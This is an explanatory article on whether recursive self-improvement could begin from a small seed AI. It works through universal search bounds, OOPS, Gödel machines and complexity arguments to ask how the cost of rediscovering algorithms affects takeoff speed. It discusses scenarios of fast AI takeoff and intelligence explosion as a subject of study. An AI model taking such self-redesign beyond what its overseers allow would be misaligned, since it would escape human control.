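# Whether recursive self-improvement could start from a small seed, and how the cost of rediscovering algorithms affects takeoff speed

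## What a small seed is and why the cost of rediscovery matters

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves itself, and the improved system is better at making the next improvement. In artificial intelligence (AI), writers on the subject usually describe it as starting from a seed AI, a program that people write once and that then takes over its own design. The seed includes both this program and whatever data, tools and tests people give it, so a few hundred lines of code with a library attached are a very different seed from the same lines on an empty computer.

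Modern computing rests on algorithms that people took a long time to find. A small seed contains few of them, so it must get them from people or find them again by search. Inherited knowledge is what a system gets from people or their writings rather than from its own search. The rediscovery cost is the computation and time a system needs to find an algorithm that people already know but it does not. If that cost is low, a tiny program might catch up with computer science fairly soon and then go beyond it. If it is very high, the program would stall, and rapid progress would have to start from a system that already holds much of what people know.

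### Where the idea came from

The mathematician Alan Turing arrived at the idea of a small seed by estimating how long it would take to program a machine to pass for a human in a written conversation. Turing (1950) guessed that the machine would need no more than a billion binary digits of storage. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his pace might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He wanted a quicker method, and proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that the child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

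Turing expected it to take several attempts to get the child machine right. An experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned and then try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to that structure as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He thought the experimenter could work faster than evolution, because someone who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it. In this scheme the experimenter redesigns the child machine, and teaching it takes about as much work as teaching a human child. The adult machine therefore gets most of what it has from people rather than discovering it for itself.

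The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computers, took the next step, to a machine that designs machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, sometimes dated 1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument starts with a machine that already outperforms every human engineer, and leaves open how to build one.

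Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute in its early years, put the start much lower. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) called for a "seed AI" that is "initially dumber than human", redesigns itself to become more intelligent, and then uses its added intelligence to redesign itself again. He revised that document until 2001, so the term may not date from 1999, but it was in use by May 2000, when *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a short mailing-list message, announced a text on how to build a seed AI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) formally defined a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement".

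Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, surveyed several types of self-improving software. Unlike the others, the recursive type gets better at making improvements. An optimising compiler, which translates source code into efficient machine instructions, does not meet this condition. If programmers run the compiler on its own source code, they get a faster compiler. If they then run the faster one on the same source code, they get the same program back, only sooner, because the compiler's skill at improving programs hasn't changed.

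The early seed AI texts don't require the seed to be small. In his 1999 plan, Yudkowsky expected a tremendous amount of original coding and design work, and rejected the view that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. The small seed is therefore a stronger hypothesis than seed AI itself. Turing's notebook comes closer to it. *The assumption of seed AI is this*, a 2007 post on a personal blog, goes further. It suggests that if intelligence fits into a short formula, as electromagnetism fits into Maxwell's equations, people may not need a seed and will just have to find the formula. Whether intelligence has such a short core is disputed, and the evidence from evolution bears on the question.

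### Finding a sorting procedure by trial

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning an input into a wanted output. The usual example is sorting numbers, a problem small enough that a person can search for an algorithm by hand.

Suppose a machine holds three numbers in three places and has three instructions. Each instruction compares the numbers in two of the places (first and second, second and third, or first and third) and swaps them if the larger comes first. A program is a string of these instructions, so there are 3 programs of length one, 9 of length two and 27 of length three. The search space is the set of candidate programs that a search looks through. The searcher also needs an evaluator, which is a test that scores each candidate. A sensible evaluator runs the candidate on all six orderings of three different numbers and accepts it if it sorts all six.

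None of the twelve shorter programs passes, but six of the 27 programs of length three do. A search that takes the instructions in the order given above succeeds on its sixteenth try, with a program that compares first and second, then second and third, then first and second again. This is bubble sort, and the search rediscovered it without any information about what sorting is for. The result depended heavily on the evaluator, however. If the evaluator had tested only the sequence 2, 1, 3, the first candidate would have passed, and the search would have stopped with a program that does not sort every sequence.

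Researchers use the same loop on real software. *Using Program Synthesis for Program Analysis* (2015) describes a search that starts with programs of length one and moves to the next length only after establishing that no program of the current length meets the specification, so the first program it finds is as short as possible. In *Just-in-Time Learning for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (2020), a search in order of size needed to look at no more than 2,048 candidates to find a text-editing program of size ten, while a search in order of nesting depth would have had to explore about 30 million. But the number of programs still grew exponentially with size, and the search by size failed to find a program of size 19 within twenty minutes.

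The cost of rediscovering an algorithm also depends on how people describe programs to the machine. In the example above, the compare-and-swap instruction does much of the sorting, and someone who already understood sorting chose it. *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs* (2020) treats a program as a table that assigns one of 28 instructions to each state the machine can be in. For bubble sort or insertion sort (another elementary method), it estimates about 3.48 × 10¹⁰ possible states, which gives 28 to the power of 3.48 × 10¹⁰ possible programs, a number with roughly fifty billion digits. A sensible search would need far fewer tries, because this count includes every arbitrary table. The vast majority have no pattern, and a search that favours short programs would never try most of these. But much of the gap between 27 and that number comes from the choice of description,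 which people made in both cases.

One case in between is MAKESPEARE, a system described in *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018) that searches for programs made of low-level machine instructions. Given a sorting task, it produced a program of 14 instructions (not counting lines that only hold arguments) that turned out to be comb sort. Donald Knuth had suggested that method in 1973, and others came upon it independently in 1980 and 1991, so people had also done the work of discovering it more than once. MAKESPEARE's version has no stopping rule and ends only when its time runs out. It is still a real rediscovery, though the program is short and people supplied the instruction set and training examples.

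It is easy to be wrong about what a search has ruled out, even when the task is only to sort three numbers. The developers of AlphaDev, a system that looks for fast machine code by trial and reward, reported a 17-instruction program for this task, one instruction shorter than the human benchmark. They said that a brute-force search had proved that no shorter program exists. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) then presented two shorter ones. Whatever caused the error, an exhaustive search covers only the instructions and programs that its designers include.

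### Three starting points that people confuse

Arguments about small seeds often slide between three quite different systems.

A small isolated program has its own code, a computer and an evaluator. It has no text to read and nobody to ask, so it bears the full cost of rediscovering every algorithm it needs. People still supply its processor, its programming language and, most importantly, its evaluator, and the sorting example shows how much these can reveal about the algorithm it has to find.

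A small program that can read human knowledge is in a much better position. The 2007 blog post also suggests that an AI able to make sense of Wikipedia would quickly pick up knowledge across many fields, which would help it digest harder texts. The post offers no evidence, but the mechanism is plausible, and Turing had already given a reason why reading should beat trial and error. If a teacher can only reward and punish, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. An evaluator that returns only pass or fail is similarly limited to one yes or no per candidate, whereas a page of a textbook can contain a whole algorithm. For anything people have written down, the work of rediscovering it is therefore reduced to roughly the work of reading it. It is still unclear how a small program would come to read. If people build the ability in, the seed may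 no longer be small, and if the program has to learn, it first needs teaching or a great deal of computation.

A trained language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing. The code needed just to run it can fit into fewer than a thousand lines. What it learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A fairly small model with seven billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. By Turing's figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, that is enough to store more than fifty sets. Counting lines of code greatly understates the size of this seed, since the weights include many published algorithms in some form.

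Removing knowledge from a model's weights gives an indication of how much they contribute. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) did this with unlearning, which is further training that suppresses a chosen piece of knowledge. Two of the three models could solve almost every task before unlearning, but afterwards 9 of the 20 algorithms were not reinvented by any of the three without hints. Even with the knowledge in its weights, no system has yet taken over its own design completely. According to Der Spiegel (2026), AI can already improve small parts of its own software, such as code that affects how quickly a model trains, but no AI can yet create a complete, improved copy of itself.

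Results from one system therefore may not apply to another. A self-improving program built on a language model may do very well, but its success is weak evidence about an isolated program, because it did not have to discover for itself most of what it uses. The failure of blind search at modest program sizes is equally weak evidence against self-improvement built on a language model.

### What a delay would and would not change

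Three questions need separate answers: whether a small seed can bootstrap itself, meaning that it keeps improving without new help from people until it can do what they can; how long it would need to recover the algorithms that people already have; and whether that delay would affect takeoff speed. A search that tries ever longer programs will eventually reach any given program, but it may take billions of years. Even a recovery time of a million years would not hold back a developer who starts from a trained model and skips the recovery.

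Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. In a 2001 text, Yudkowsky described a slow takeoff as one lasting months or years, and a hard takeoff, now more often called a fast one, as lasting weeks or hours. He thought a very rapid takeoff was the most likely. Even a slow takeoff lasting a few years would be abrupt by the standards of most technologies.

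This definition measures takeoff speed from the point at which a system reaches human-level research ability. If an isolated seed took forty years to reach that level and one week to go far past it, the takeoff would still be fast, because rediscovery would have delayed its start without slowing it. Rediscovery bears on the speed only if the same kind of search still limits progress after that point. It might, since even a system that has learned every known algorithm has to search for new ones. The effort needed to find known algorithms without help is one of the few available clues to the effort needed to find new ones. The clue is imperfect because the undiscovered algorithms may be harder to find, and a system that has reached the edge of human knowledge will have better tools for the search than a bare seed.

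In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes an "intelligence fizzle", which would happen if search still took a lot of work. The argument is that most search spaces are exponentially large, so an AI that puts w units of work into improving itself gains only about log(w). If it reinvests the gain, it gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. With a million units of work and base-ten logarithms, the first round yields 6 and the second, with the gain added to the work, yields about 6.000003, so reinvestment barely increases the yield. In the opposite case, which he calls the "intelligence explosion", each round of improvement makes a larger one possible.

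Self-improvement need not stall when the cost of rediscovering algorithms is high, if the AI can improve in other ways. *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model* describes a hypothetical AI with three ways to advance: earning money to buy hardware, making small adjustments to its own code, and searching by brute force for a better algorithm. Only the brute-force search involves anything like the cost of rediscovery, and estimating its share of the total improvement requires a growth model.

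No single kind of evidence settles these questions. Proofs about search cover every possible program but don't account for the shortcuts a particular program might use. Evolution and the history of science show what happened under conditions that no AI project will repeat. Experiments measure rediscovery directly, but so far only on short programs or on models that people have already trained. Growth models need those measurements as inputs to estimate takeoff speed.

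## How long blind search for an algorithm takes, in theory

A seed that knows no algorithms can still try every possible program. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published a way to do this that is guaranteed to find a solution if one exists and the machine can check it. His method puts an upper limit on how long a small isolated seed would take to rediscover an algorithm. That limit depends far more on the length of the program it is looking for than on the speed of the computer.

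### Levin's universal search

A search that runs each program to completion before trying the next will get stuck on the first one that never stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no general test can identify all such programs in advance. Levin's method, universal search, avoids this problem by dividing running time among the programs. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide to the field, introduces the idea with two algorithms. Someone who doesn't know which is faster can run both at half speed and wait at most twice as long as the faster one needs. Levin extended this to all programs at once, giving shorter programs larger shares of the time. The search also has to check every output, because most programs print something useless.

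Chedid (2017) sets out the procedure in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*. The search begins with a budget of T = 2 steps. It runs each program of at most log₂ T bits for T/2^l steps, where l is the program's length in bits, so a one-bit program gets half the budget, a two-bit program a quarter, and so on. The search stops if an output passes the test; otherwise it doubles T and starts again with the shortest programs. No program may be the beginning of another, which ensures that the shares never add up to more than the budget.

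Suppose the only program that solves a problem is three bits long and needs five steps, including testing its output. It gets an eighth of each budget, so it has four steps when T is 32, which is too few, and eight when T is 64, which is enough. The rounds up to then take at most 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 126 steps in total, about three times 2³ × 5. In general, finding a solving program of L bits that runs for t steps takes about 2^L × t steps, and never more than four times that. (Chedid's proof gives a factor of two, but it assumes the last budget is exactly large enough.) Because t includes the testing, a solution that is slow to check takes longer to find.

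The table applies this to a program that runs for 1,000 steps, on a machine that does 10¹⁸ steps a second. The largest scientific supercomputers do arithmetic at roughly that rate, so the assumption is generous.

| Length of the missing program | Steps (2^L × 1,000) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about a millisecond |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10²¹ | about 19 minutes |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | about 38 years |
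| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³³ | about 40 million years |

Each extra bit of program length doubles the search time, so a machine a thousand times faster can search only about ten bits further in the same time. A hundred-bit program is short, about the length of twelve characters of ordinary text or sixteen instructions in a language that has 64 of them.

Marcus Hutter's 2002 paper, *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, presents a universal method without the factor 2^L. The method searches mainly through proofs, looking for a proof that some program solves the problem within a stated time. By Chedid's account, it then takes roughly five times as long as the fastest program it can prove correct, plus a fixed amount of time. That fixed time, however, contains 2 to the power of the length of the proof. It eventually becomes negligible for someone solving larger and larger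 cases of one problem, but for a seed it is the time needed to rediscover the algorithm.

Chedid claims to reduce the exponential factor to the square of the proof's length, but his calculation assumes that the search ends no later than the time limit of the program it finds. His procedure still takes time exponential in the proof's length, because it cannot write out a proof of l bits until its time budget exceeds 2^l steps. The assumption therefore holds only for problems so large that solving them takes more than 2^l steps anyway.

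The bound is an upper limit on how long one method takes. Other methods may be much faster on a particular problem, but they need information to guide the search. If the missing program is equally likely to be any string of L bits, and the evaluator returns only pass or fail, any search must try about half of the strings on average.

### How a library shortens the search

L is the length of a program in the language the search uses, and a search can extend that language as it goes. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of description length, proposed this in 1985. According to Chedid, Solomonoff argued that people don't start from scratch with every new problem, and that machines shouldn't either. A machine could write a new solution as a list of references to old ones.

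Naming one routine from a library of 64 known routines takes six bits, because 2⁶ = 64, so a program that makes five calls needs only about 30 bits. The machine above would find it in about a microsecond. If each routine is 40 bits long in the original language, the same program written out in full has 200 bits, and finding it in one go would take about 5 × 10³⁷ years. Finding all 64 routines first, at a millisecond each, would take less than a tenth of a second.

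These sums leave out the time the routines take to run and the need to specify which result goes into which routine. More importantly, they assume that an evaluator exists for every one of the 64 routines. Without a test that picks out a useful routine before anyone knows what it is for, the search cannot add anything to its library.

Early discoveries therefore make later ones easier to find, and their order matters. *DreamCoder* (2020) describes a system that builds a library of functions while it solves problems. In one experiment, the system started with recursion (functions that call themselves) and the basic operations of the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp. It first learned "fold", which works through a list and combines its elements, and "unfold", which builds a list. It could then express other standard list functions as short variations on these two, including "map",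 which applies an operation to every element, and "filter", which keeps only some elements. Some more advanced functions combined variations of fold and unfold.

A library can also grow too large. Naming one routine out of about a million takes 20 bits, so five calls take 100 bits, and the search again takes 40 million years. A search that keeps everything it finds gradually loses the advantage of having a library, unless it gives shorter names to the routines it is most likely to need.

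Text, examples and past results can help in the same way as a library of programs. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) proves that the logarithm of the greatest speed-up a universal solver can get from a set of data equals the algorithmic mutual information between the data and the solution. This is the number of bits by which the data shorten the shortest description of the solution. Each bit that the seed inherits and can use therefore halves the time needed to rediscover the solution. If the data share 70 bits with a solution of 100 bits, the search can fall from 40 million years to about a microsecond. The theorem gives the best case, and a real learner may get less out of the same data.

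### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber implemented the reuse of earlier solutions in a working program, OOPS, described in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2004). OOPS solves a series of tasks in a given order and freezes each solution it finds. Later programs can call the frozen code or edit a copy of it, but they cannot change the original.

For each new task, OOPS spends half its time on programs that extend the latest successful program. It tests these only on the new task, because the program they extend is frozen and already solves the earlier ones. It spends the other half on fresh programs, which have to solve every task so far. In both halves, OOPS allocates time as Levin's search does and doubles the time limit if nothing works. A candidate may also change the probabilities of the instructions that come after it, so OOPS can find programs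 that improve the search while it is running.

Schmidhuber calculates that OOPS needs at most about eight times as long as an ideal search with the same starting probabilities and the same frozen code. Dividing the time, doubling the limit, and undoing the effects of failed candidates each account for a factor of two. He expects the total slowdown on ordinary hardware to stay below a factor of about 100.

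His main experiment used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. Searching through sequences of moves soon becomes hopeless as disks are added, but a very short recursive program solves the puzzle for any number of disks.

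OOPS did not find that program at first, and after a week on a personal computer it had not solved the puzzle for more than three disks. Schmidhuber then gave it 30 easier tasks first, hoping it would learn something about recursion. The tasks were to write n ones followed by n twos, for each n from 1 to 30. OOPS solved n = 1 in less than a second, n = 2 in about ten seconds and n = 3 in about a minute, each time by extending its previous program. The resulting programs were clumsy and worked only for lengths already solved. After about 0.3 days, OOPS replaced them with a short recursive program that solved every length up to 6. This program also solved the remaining 24 tasks, which took about 20 milliseconds.

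The 30 Hanoi tasks came next. OOPS solved the puzzle for one disk almost at once, for two disks after more than a day, and for three disks on about the third day. The program for three disks worked for any number of disks, so OOPS solved the other 27 tasks just by running it. All 60 tasks took about four days, and OOPS tested some 94 billion program prefixes in that time.

The final Hanoi program has ten instructions. The first three raise the probabilities of the instructions in the earlier ones-and-twos program, and the other seven solve the puzzle. Without the earlier program, those seven would have had a probability of about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 44 bits. With it, the whole ten-instruction program had a probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹¹, or 33 bits, which is about two thousand times higher. Schmidhuber estimates that reusing the earlier program made the search about a thousand times faster, and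 that the search would otherwise have taken several years.

Schmidhuber had also built a good deal into OOPS, which started with 73 instructions, including ones for defining and calling functions. Five were specific to the tasks: two wrote a 1 or a 2, one moved a disk, and two swapped the roles of the pegs. Each Hanoi task came with symbols for the pegs and the number of disks. He also raised the probabilities of instructions he expected to be useful, and changed some of these settings between the two sets of tasks.

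The choice of instructions mattered more than the learning. Schmidhuber calculates that if OOPS had had only the seven instructions that the working part uses, each equally likely, that part would have had a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, or 20 bits. OOPS could then have solved the ten-disk puzzle in less than an hour without first learning from easier tasks. Removing the unnecessary instructions would have saved about 24 bits, while learning from the earlier tasks saved eleven.

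Schmidhuber also chose the order of the tasks. OOPS does not break a hard task into easier ones whose solutions it could freeze, and he warns that solving a badly chosen series can take longer than solving the final task alone. A well-chosen series of tasks is inherited knowledge by the definition used here, even if it contains no algorithms.

Schmidhuber also estimated how far faster hardware could take such a system, by applying a theoretical limit on how much computation a kilogram of matter can do to a computer with the mass of the Sun. In one minute, such a machine might find an additional program of 200 bits that runs for 10²⁰ steps. It would still fail on problems that require 300 additional bits, and he expected no machine to solve those within the next few centuries. This limits how much the system can add at once to what it already has. Many short additions can still make a very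 long program, so a small seed could get a long way if there is a path on which every addition is short and has its own test.

### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

Universal search never gets better at searching, because the procedure that allocates its time stays the same. OOPS can adjust its probabilities, but its outer procedure is also fixed. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a design whose software has no fixed part. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still calls this design the strictest mathematical realisation of recursive self-improvement.

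A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, the resources each operation uses and whatever its designers know about its environment. A utility function defines success, for example as the expected total reward over the machine's remaining lifetime. The proof searcher runs short programs that generate proofs, and divides time among them much as Levin's search does. It searches for new code together with a proof that switching to that code now will bring more utility than continuing with the current code. When it finds both, the machine runs the new code, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

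Schmidhuber's main theorem is that every such rewrite is "globally optimal", in the narrow sense that the machine has proved switching now to be better than continuing its current search, which might find a better rewrite later. The machine therefore won't accept a small improvement that is expected to rule out a larger one. The theorem assumes the axioms are consistent, and in practice they also have to be true of the hardware and the environment.

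This does not mean that the machine will improve quickly, or at all. A separate theorem says that if some program could generate the required proof in f steps, the first proof searcher needs at most a constant multiple of f steps. The constant is 1 divided by the starting probability of that program. For a program of ten instructions, each chosen from 73 equally likely ones, the constant is about 4 × 10¹⁸. If f is 1,000, the machine in the table above would need a little over an hour. With twenty instructions, it would need almost 600 trillion years. Until its first rewrite, then, a Gödel machine's search time grows exponentially with the length of the program it needs to find, as in blind search.

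After that it may do better. Schmidhuber stresses that Levin's search can never reduce its constant, whereas a Gödel machine could prove that a faster proof searcher is worth having and install it. Some proofs of this kind should be short. If a change doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to make, it is clearly worthwhile for a machine that will run for a long time. But Gödel showed that any consistent formal system which includes arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so the machine has to ignore some rewrites that would help. It also has to ignore rewrites whose benefit it could prove only with more time or memory than it has.

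Schmidhuber is not worried by this, because he thinks people can't do much with a rewrite that has no proof either. But programmers often adopt a new method because it did well in tests, and few prove that it will be better in future. A machine that requires proof misses all the improvements that only testing can reveal. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system built on language models, therefore uses tests instead of proofs.

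### When self-improvement makes the search fast

The methods so far all take time that grows exponentially with the length of the missing program. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) describes a model that avoids nearly all of this exponential search time. In the model, each program in a finite set generates others from the set with fixed probabilities. The system holds one program at a time, uses it to generate another, and switches to the new one if it has a better score. A program's score is the expected number of steps from it to the best program in the set, so programs that tend to lead to better ones score well.

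Wang gives an example with four programs, of which program 1 is the best. Program 3 generates all four with equal probability, so a system that starts with program 3 and switches only to program 1 needs four steps on average to reach it. Program 2 generates program 1 three times out of four. If the system can also switch from program 3 to program 2, the average falls to about 2.7 steps.

In larger simulations Wang used up to 2²⁰ programs, about a million. The starting program could generate any program in the set with equal probability. Every other program could generate between 10 and 100 programs, which Wang picked at random. The expected number of steps grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs. If the same held for real programs, searching for a 100-bit program would take only a few times as long as searching for a 20-bit one.

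The result depends on the score. To calculate it, Wang's procedure starts from the best program and works backwards through the whole set, which he acknowledges takes longer than finding the best program by trying them all. The simulated search is quick because this slower calculation has already found the answer and produced scores that lead to it. Such guidance can greatly shorten a search. A thief may need ten billion tries to open a ten-dial combination lock that gives no sign until all ten digits are right, but at most a hundred if each dial clicks at its correct digit.

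The random links between programs also help, because a program that can generate dozens of others, drawn from the whole set, has a good chance of hitting one that ranks far higher. In Wang's simulations, the rank of the current program improved exponentially before it reached the best one. Real programs may offer fewer such jumps, since a small change to a program usually produces something similar or something broken. Wang also assumes that the system makes no use of its history and that the score is never wrong. He suggests that a practical system could instead score programs by how well they do on program-design tasks that it can check, but he leaves open what happens if the scores are noisy or biased. His model shows that recursive self-improvement can be very fast when there is an accurate test of the ability to improve that takes little compute. It does not address the hard part, which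 is whether such a test exists for real software.

### The objection from worst-case hardness

Some critics of fast takeoff think that finding good algorithms is intractable, so no clever method can make the search fast. A problem is in the class NP if a machine can check a proposed solution quickly. One such problem is finding a program that is no longer than a given length and passes given tests within a given number of steps. Nobody knows a method that solves the hardest problems in NP quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

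The technology writer Ramez Naam applied this kind of reasoning to self-improvement. He expects the difficulty of designing a mind to grow much faster than the mind's ability, as with many problems in chemistry. A reader of his blog worked out several versions. In one, a mind of level 1 can build a mind of level 2, and the difficulty rises with the square of the level. Successive minds then have levels of about 1, 2, 2.8 and 3.4, and never get past 4. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued more loosely that people will not run out of work, because some mathematical problems will always be hard or impossible for computers.

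Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that hardness results usually concern methods that must find the exact best answer to every case of a problem, including the worst, and that few practical tasks require this. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, the worst cases are impractical to solve. Yet people have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible.

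Special cases can also be much easier than the general problem. Sorting n items only by comparing them takes time at least proportional to n × log(n). If the items are numbers in a limited range, a program can count them instead, and the time grows only in proportion to n. Random choices can speed up a method if an occasional wrong answer does no harm.

Gwern's other main point is that complexity classes leave out constant factors. They describe how running time grows with the size of a problem, not how long any particular case takes. Better code or special hardware can make one system several orders of magnitude faster than another that faces the same growth, and a powerful system can also obtain more computers. Levin's search is an extreme example of how much constant factors can matter. If a fast method for every problem in NP exists, his search already matches it up to a constant factor,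 but that factor is 2^L, which makes the search useless in practice.

These replies vary in strength when the task is to find an algorithm. More hardware and faster code help only a little, because even a million-fold speedup lets a blind search find programs just 20 bits longer in the same time. Special cases help much more, because a search that can exploit some regularity in the problem can skip most programs. Whether approximation helps depends on what the algorithm is for. A route planner that is slightly worse than the best is still useful, and a search can keep it and improve it step by step. But if the algorithm is meant to unlock encrypted files, a key with almost all of its bits right usually opens nothing and gives no hint about the remaining bits.

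## Whether a closed program can gain knowledge it did not start with

Given enough time, universal search finds any program that its test can recognise. But some critics of self-improvement argue that a program cut off from outside information can never become much more than it was at the start, however long it runs. They measure a program by its description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. A closed program, which gets no new input and no truly random numbers, can hardly increase its description length by rewriting itself. The dispute is over whether this limits what the program can do.

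### Why rewriting adds so few bits

In *Is there a model for RSI?*, the programmer Matt Mahoney (2008) asked a mailing list for a model of agents that make themselves more intelligent without help. He ruled out agents that receive outside advice, and also random variation followed by an outside test that the agents did not choose. Yampolskiy summarises a formal definition that Mahoney later proposed. A goal is a function that gives every output a score. One program improves on another if both have the same goal and the first at some point scores higher and never scores lower after that. A program is recursively self-improving if it outputs a better program, which outputs a better one still, and so on without end.

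Each program in this sequence fully determines the next. Anyone who has the first program and the number n can therefore produce the nth by running the first, running its output, and repeating until the count is complete. If K stands for description length and Pₙ for the nth program, then

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + K(n) + c,

where c is the fixed number of bits needed for the instruction to keep going. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends. A million is just under 2²⁰, so a million rewrites add about 20 bits, and a billion add about 30. At eight bits per character, 20 bits is less than three characters of text.

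Yampolskiy gives the bound as "O(log n)", meaning at most proportional to log n, and infers that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice. This notation omits the length of the first program, which may be large. A trained language model of many billions of bits could still have that many after a million closed rewrites, along with about 20 more bits.

By the same formula, adding 100 bits takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, rewrites. The same exponential growth makes blind search slow.

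The bound still applies if the seed includes tests. A test result that the program can compute from what it already contains adds nothing to its description length, even after a million tests, whereas a yes-or-no result that depends on a measurement of the outside world can add at most one bit.

The search for a way to sort three numbers was closed in this sense. Its result can be described very briefly as the first program on the list that sorts all six orderings. By this measure, the instructions, the search order and the evaluator already contained bubble sort, so finding it added no information. The bound therefore does not prevent a closed seed from rediscovering any algorithm that it can test for, nor does it show how long that would take.

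### Whether a machine can output a more complex one

Mahoney's list of arguments against self-improvement included the simpler claim that no machine can output a machine with a greater description length than its own. Yampolskiy repeats this claim in his survey. Peter de Blanc, another member of the mailing list, found a counterexample. McCabe (2008), also in *Is there a model for RSI?*, quotes it in full.

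De Blanc imagines a machine that builds a copy of itself and raises a model number stored in the copy's memory by one. Its descendants form an endless series of different machines. If a machine's complexity is the length of its shortest description, only finitely many machines can be as simple as machine 1 or simpler, so the series must include more complex ones. Let machine N be the first descendant more complex than machine 1. Machine N − 1 is no more complex than machine 1, so it builds a machine more complex than itself.

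McCabe accepts the counterexample and gives the correct rule, which is that the description length of an output is at most that of the program plus that of its input, plus a small constant. A machine can therefore produce a machine whose description is longer than its own, but only by a few bits. These gains don't add up to millions of bits over a million machines, because description length can also fall from one machine to the next. For example, the model number 1,000,000 has a shorter description than most six-digit numbers, since "ten to the sixth" is enough.

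McCabe also doubts that description length is worth measuring here. A billion personal computers can do far more work than one, but their description is only slightly longer because it adds just the number of copies.

### How a short description can produce a capable program

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind built to play board games, shows the difference between description length and ability. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that AlphaZero learned only from the rules and from playing against itself, without any human games. The rules and the learning procedure are simple to describe, but the trained network is large and plays better than any person.

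In principle, the rules, the learning code, the starting value of a random-number generator and the number of games to play are enough to describe that network. Its description after ten million games is only about 24 bits longer than its description after one game, so by this measure the two versions are nearly the same program, even though the network has learned almost nothing after one game.

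AlphaZero's designers gave it a neural network, a search method, and a perfect evaluator, since the rules of the game determine who has won. AlphaZero never changed its own learning procedure. It is strong evidence that a closed program can become far more capable without becoming much more complex, but it provides little evidence about whether a small program could have invented AlphaZero's methods.

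The example also shows the weakness in a short proof by Yampolskiy. The proof assumes that a program cannot solve a certain problem. If the program could rewrite itself into one that can, then it could have solved the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. The proof works only if "can solve" includes everything the program might do after any number of rewrites. In that sense, AlphaZero could play at champion level before any training, even though it played badly then. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Complexity and Intelligence*, compares this kind of reasoning to the claim that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist.

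The trained version has the saved result of a long computation, which the untrained version lacks. Suppose a program stores a 600-digit number that is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. Saving the smaller prime, which is about 1,000 bits long, adds almost nothing to the program's description length, because "the smallest prime factor of the stored number" already identifies it. But no publicly known method could find that prime on today's computers within a human lifetime, and a program that has saved it can use it at once.

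The physicist Charles Bennett proposed measuring this stored work by "logical depth", which is roughly the time needed to compute an object from its shortest description. According to *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process is very unlikely to. A closed program can therefore become deeper, but only by running for a long time. Schmidhuber's OOPS gained depth this way when it froze its early solutions for later use.

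Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of how much a learner with limited time can learn from data. Among all programs that run within the limit, they choose the one that minimises its own length plus the average number of bits it needs to encode the data. They call the length of that program the data's epiplexity, and treat the remaining bits as noise. In Conway's Game of Life, a few rules decide which cells on a grid live or die. An observer with unlimited time can simulate every step from those rules. An observer with less time does better by learning which moving shapes appear on the grid and how they interact, so it has more to learn than the rules contain.

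However, computation does not always produce something worth learning. A good pseudorandom generator turns a short key into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from random bits, and Finzi and colleagues prove that such a string has almost no epiplexity. They also prove, assuming that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size, which they acknowledge is a very modest amount of structure. Their theory explains how AlphaZero could learn so much from simple rules, but it does not guarantee that other closed programs will do the same.

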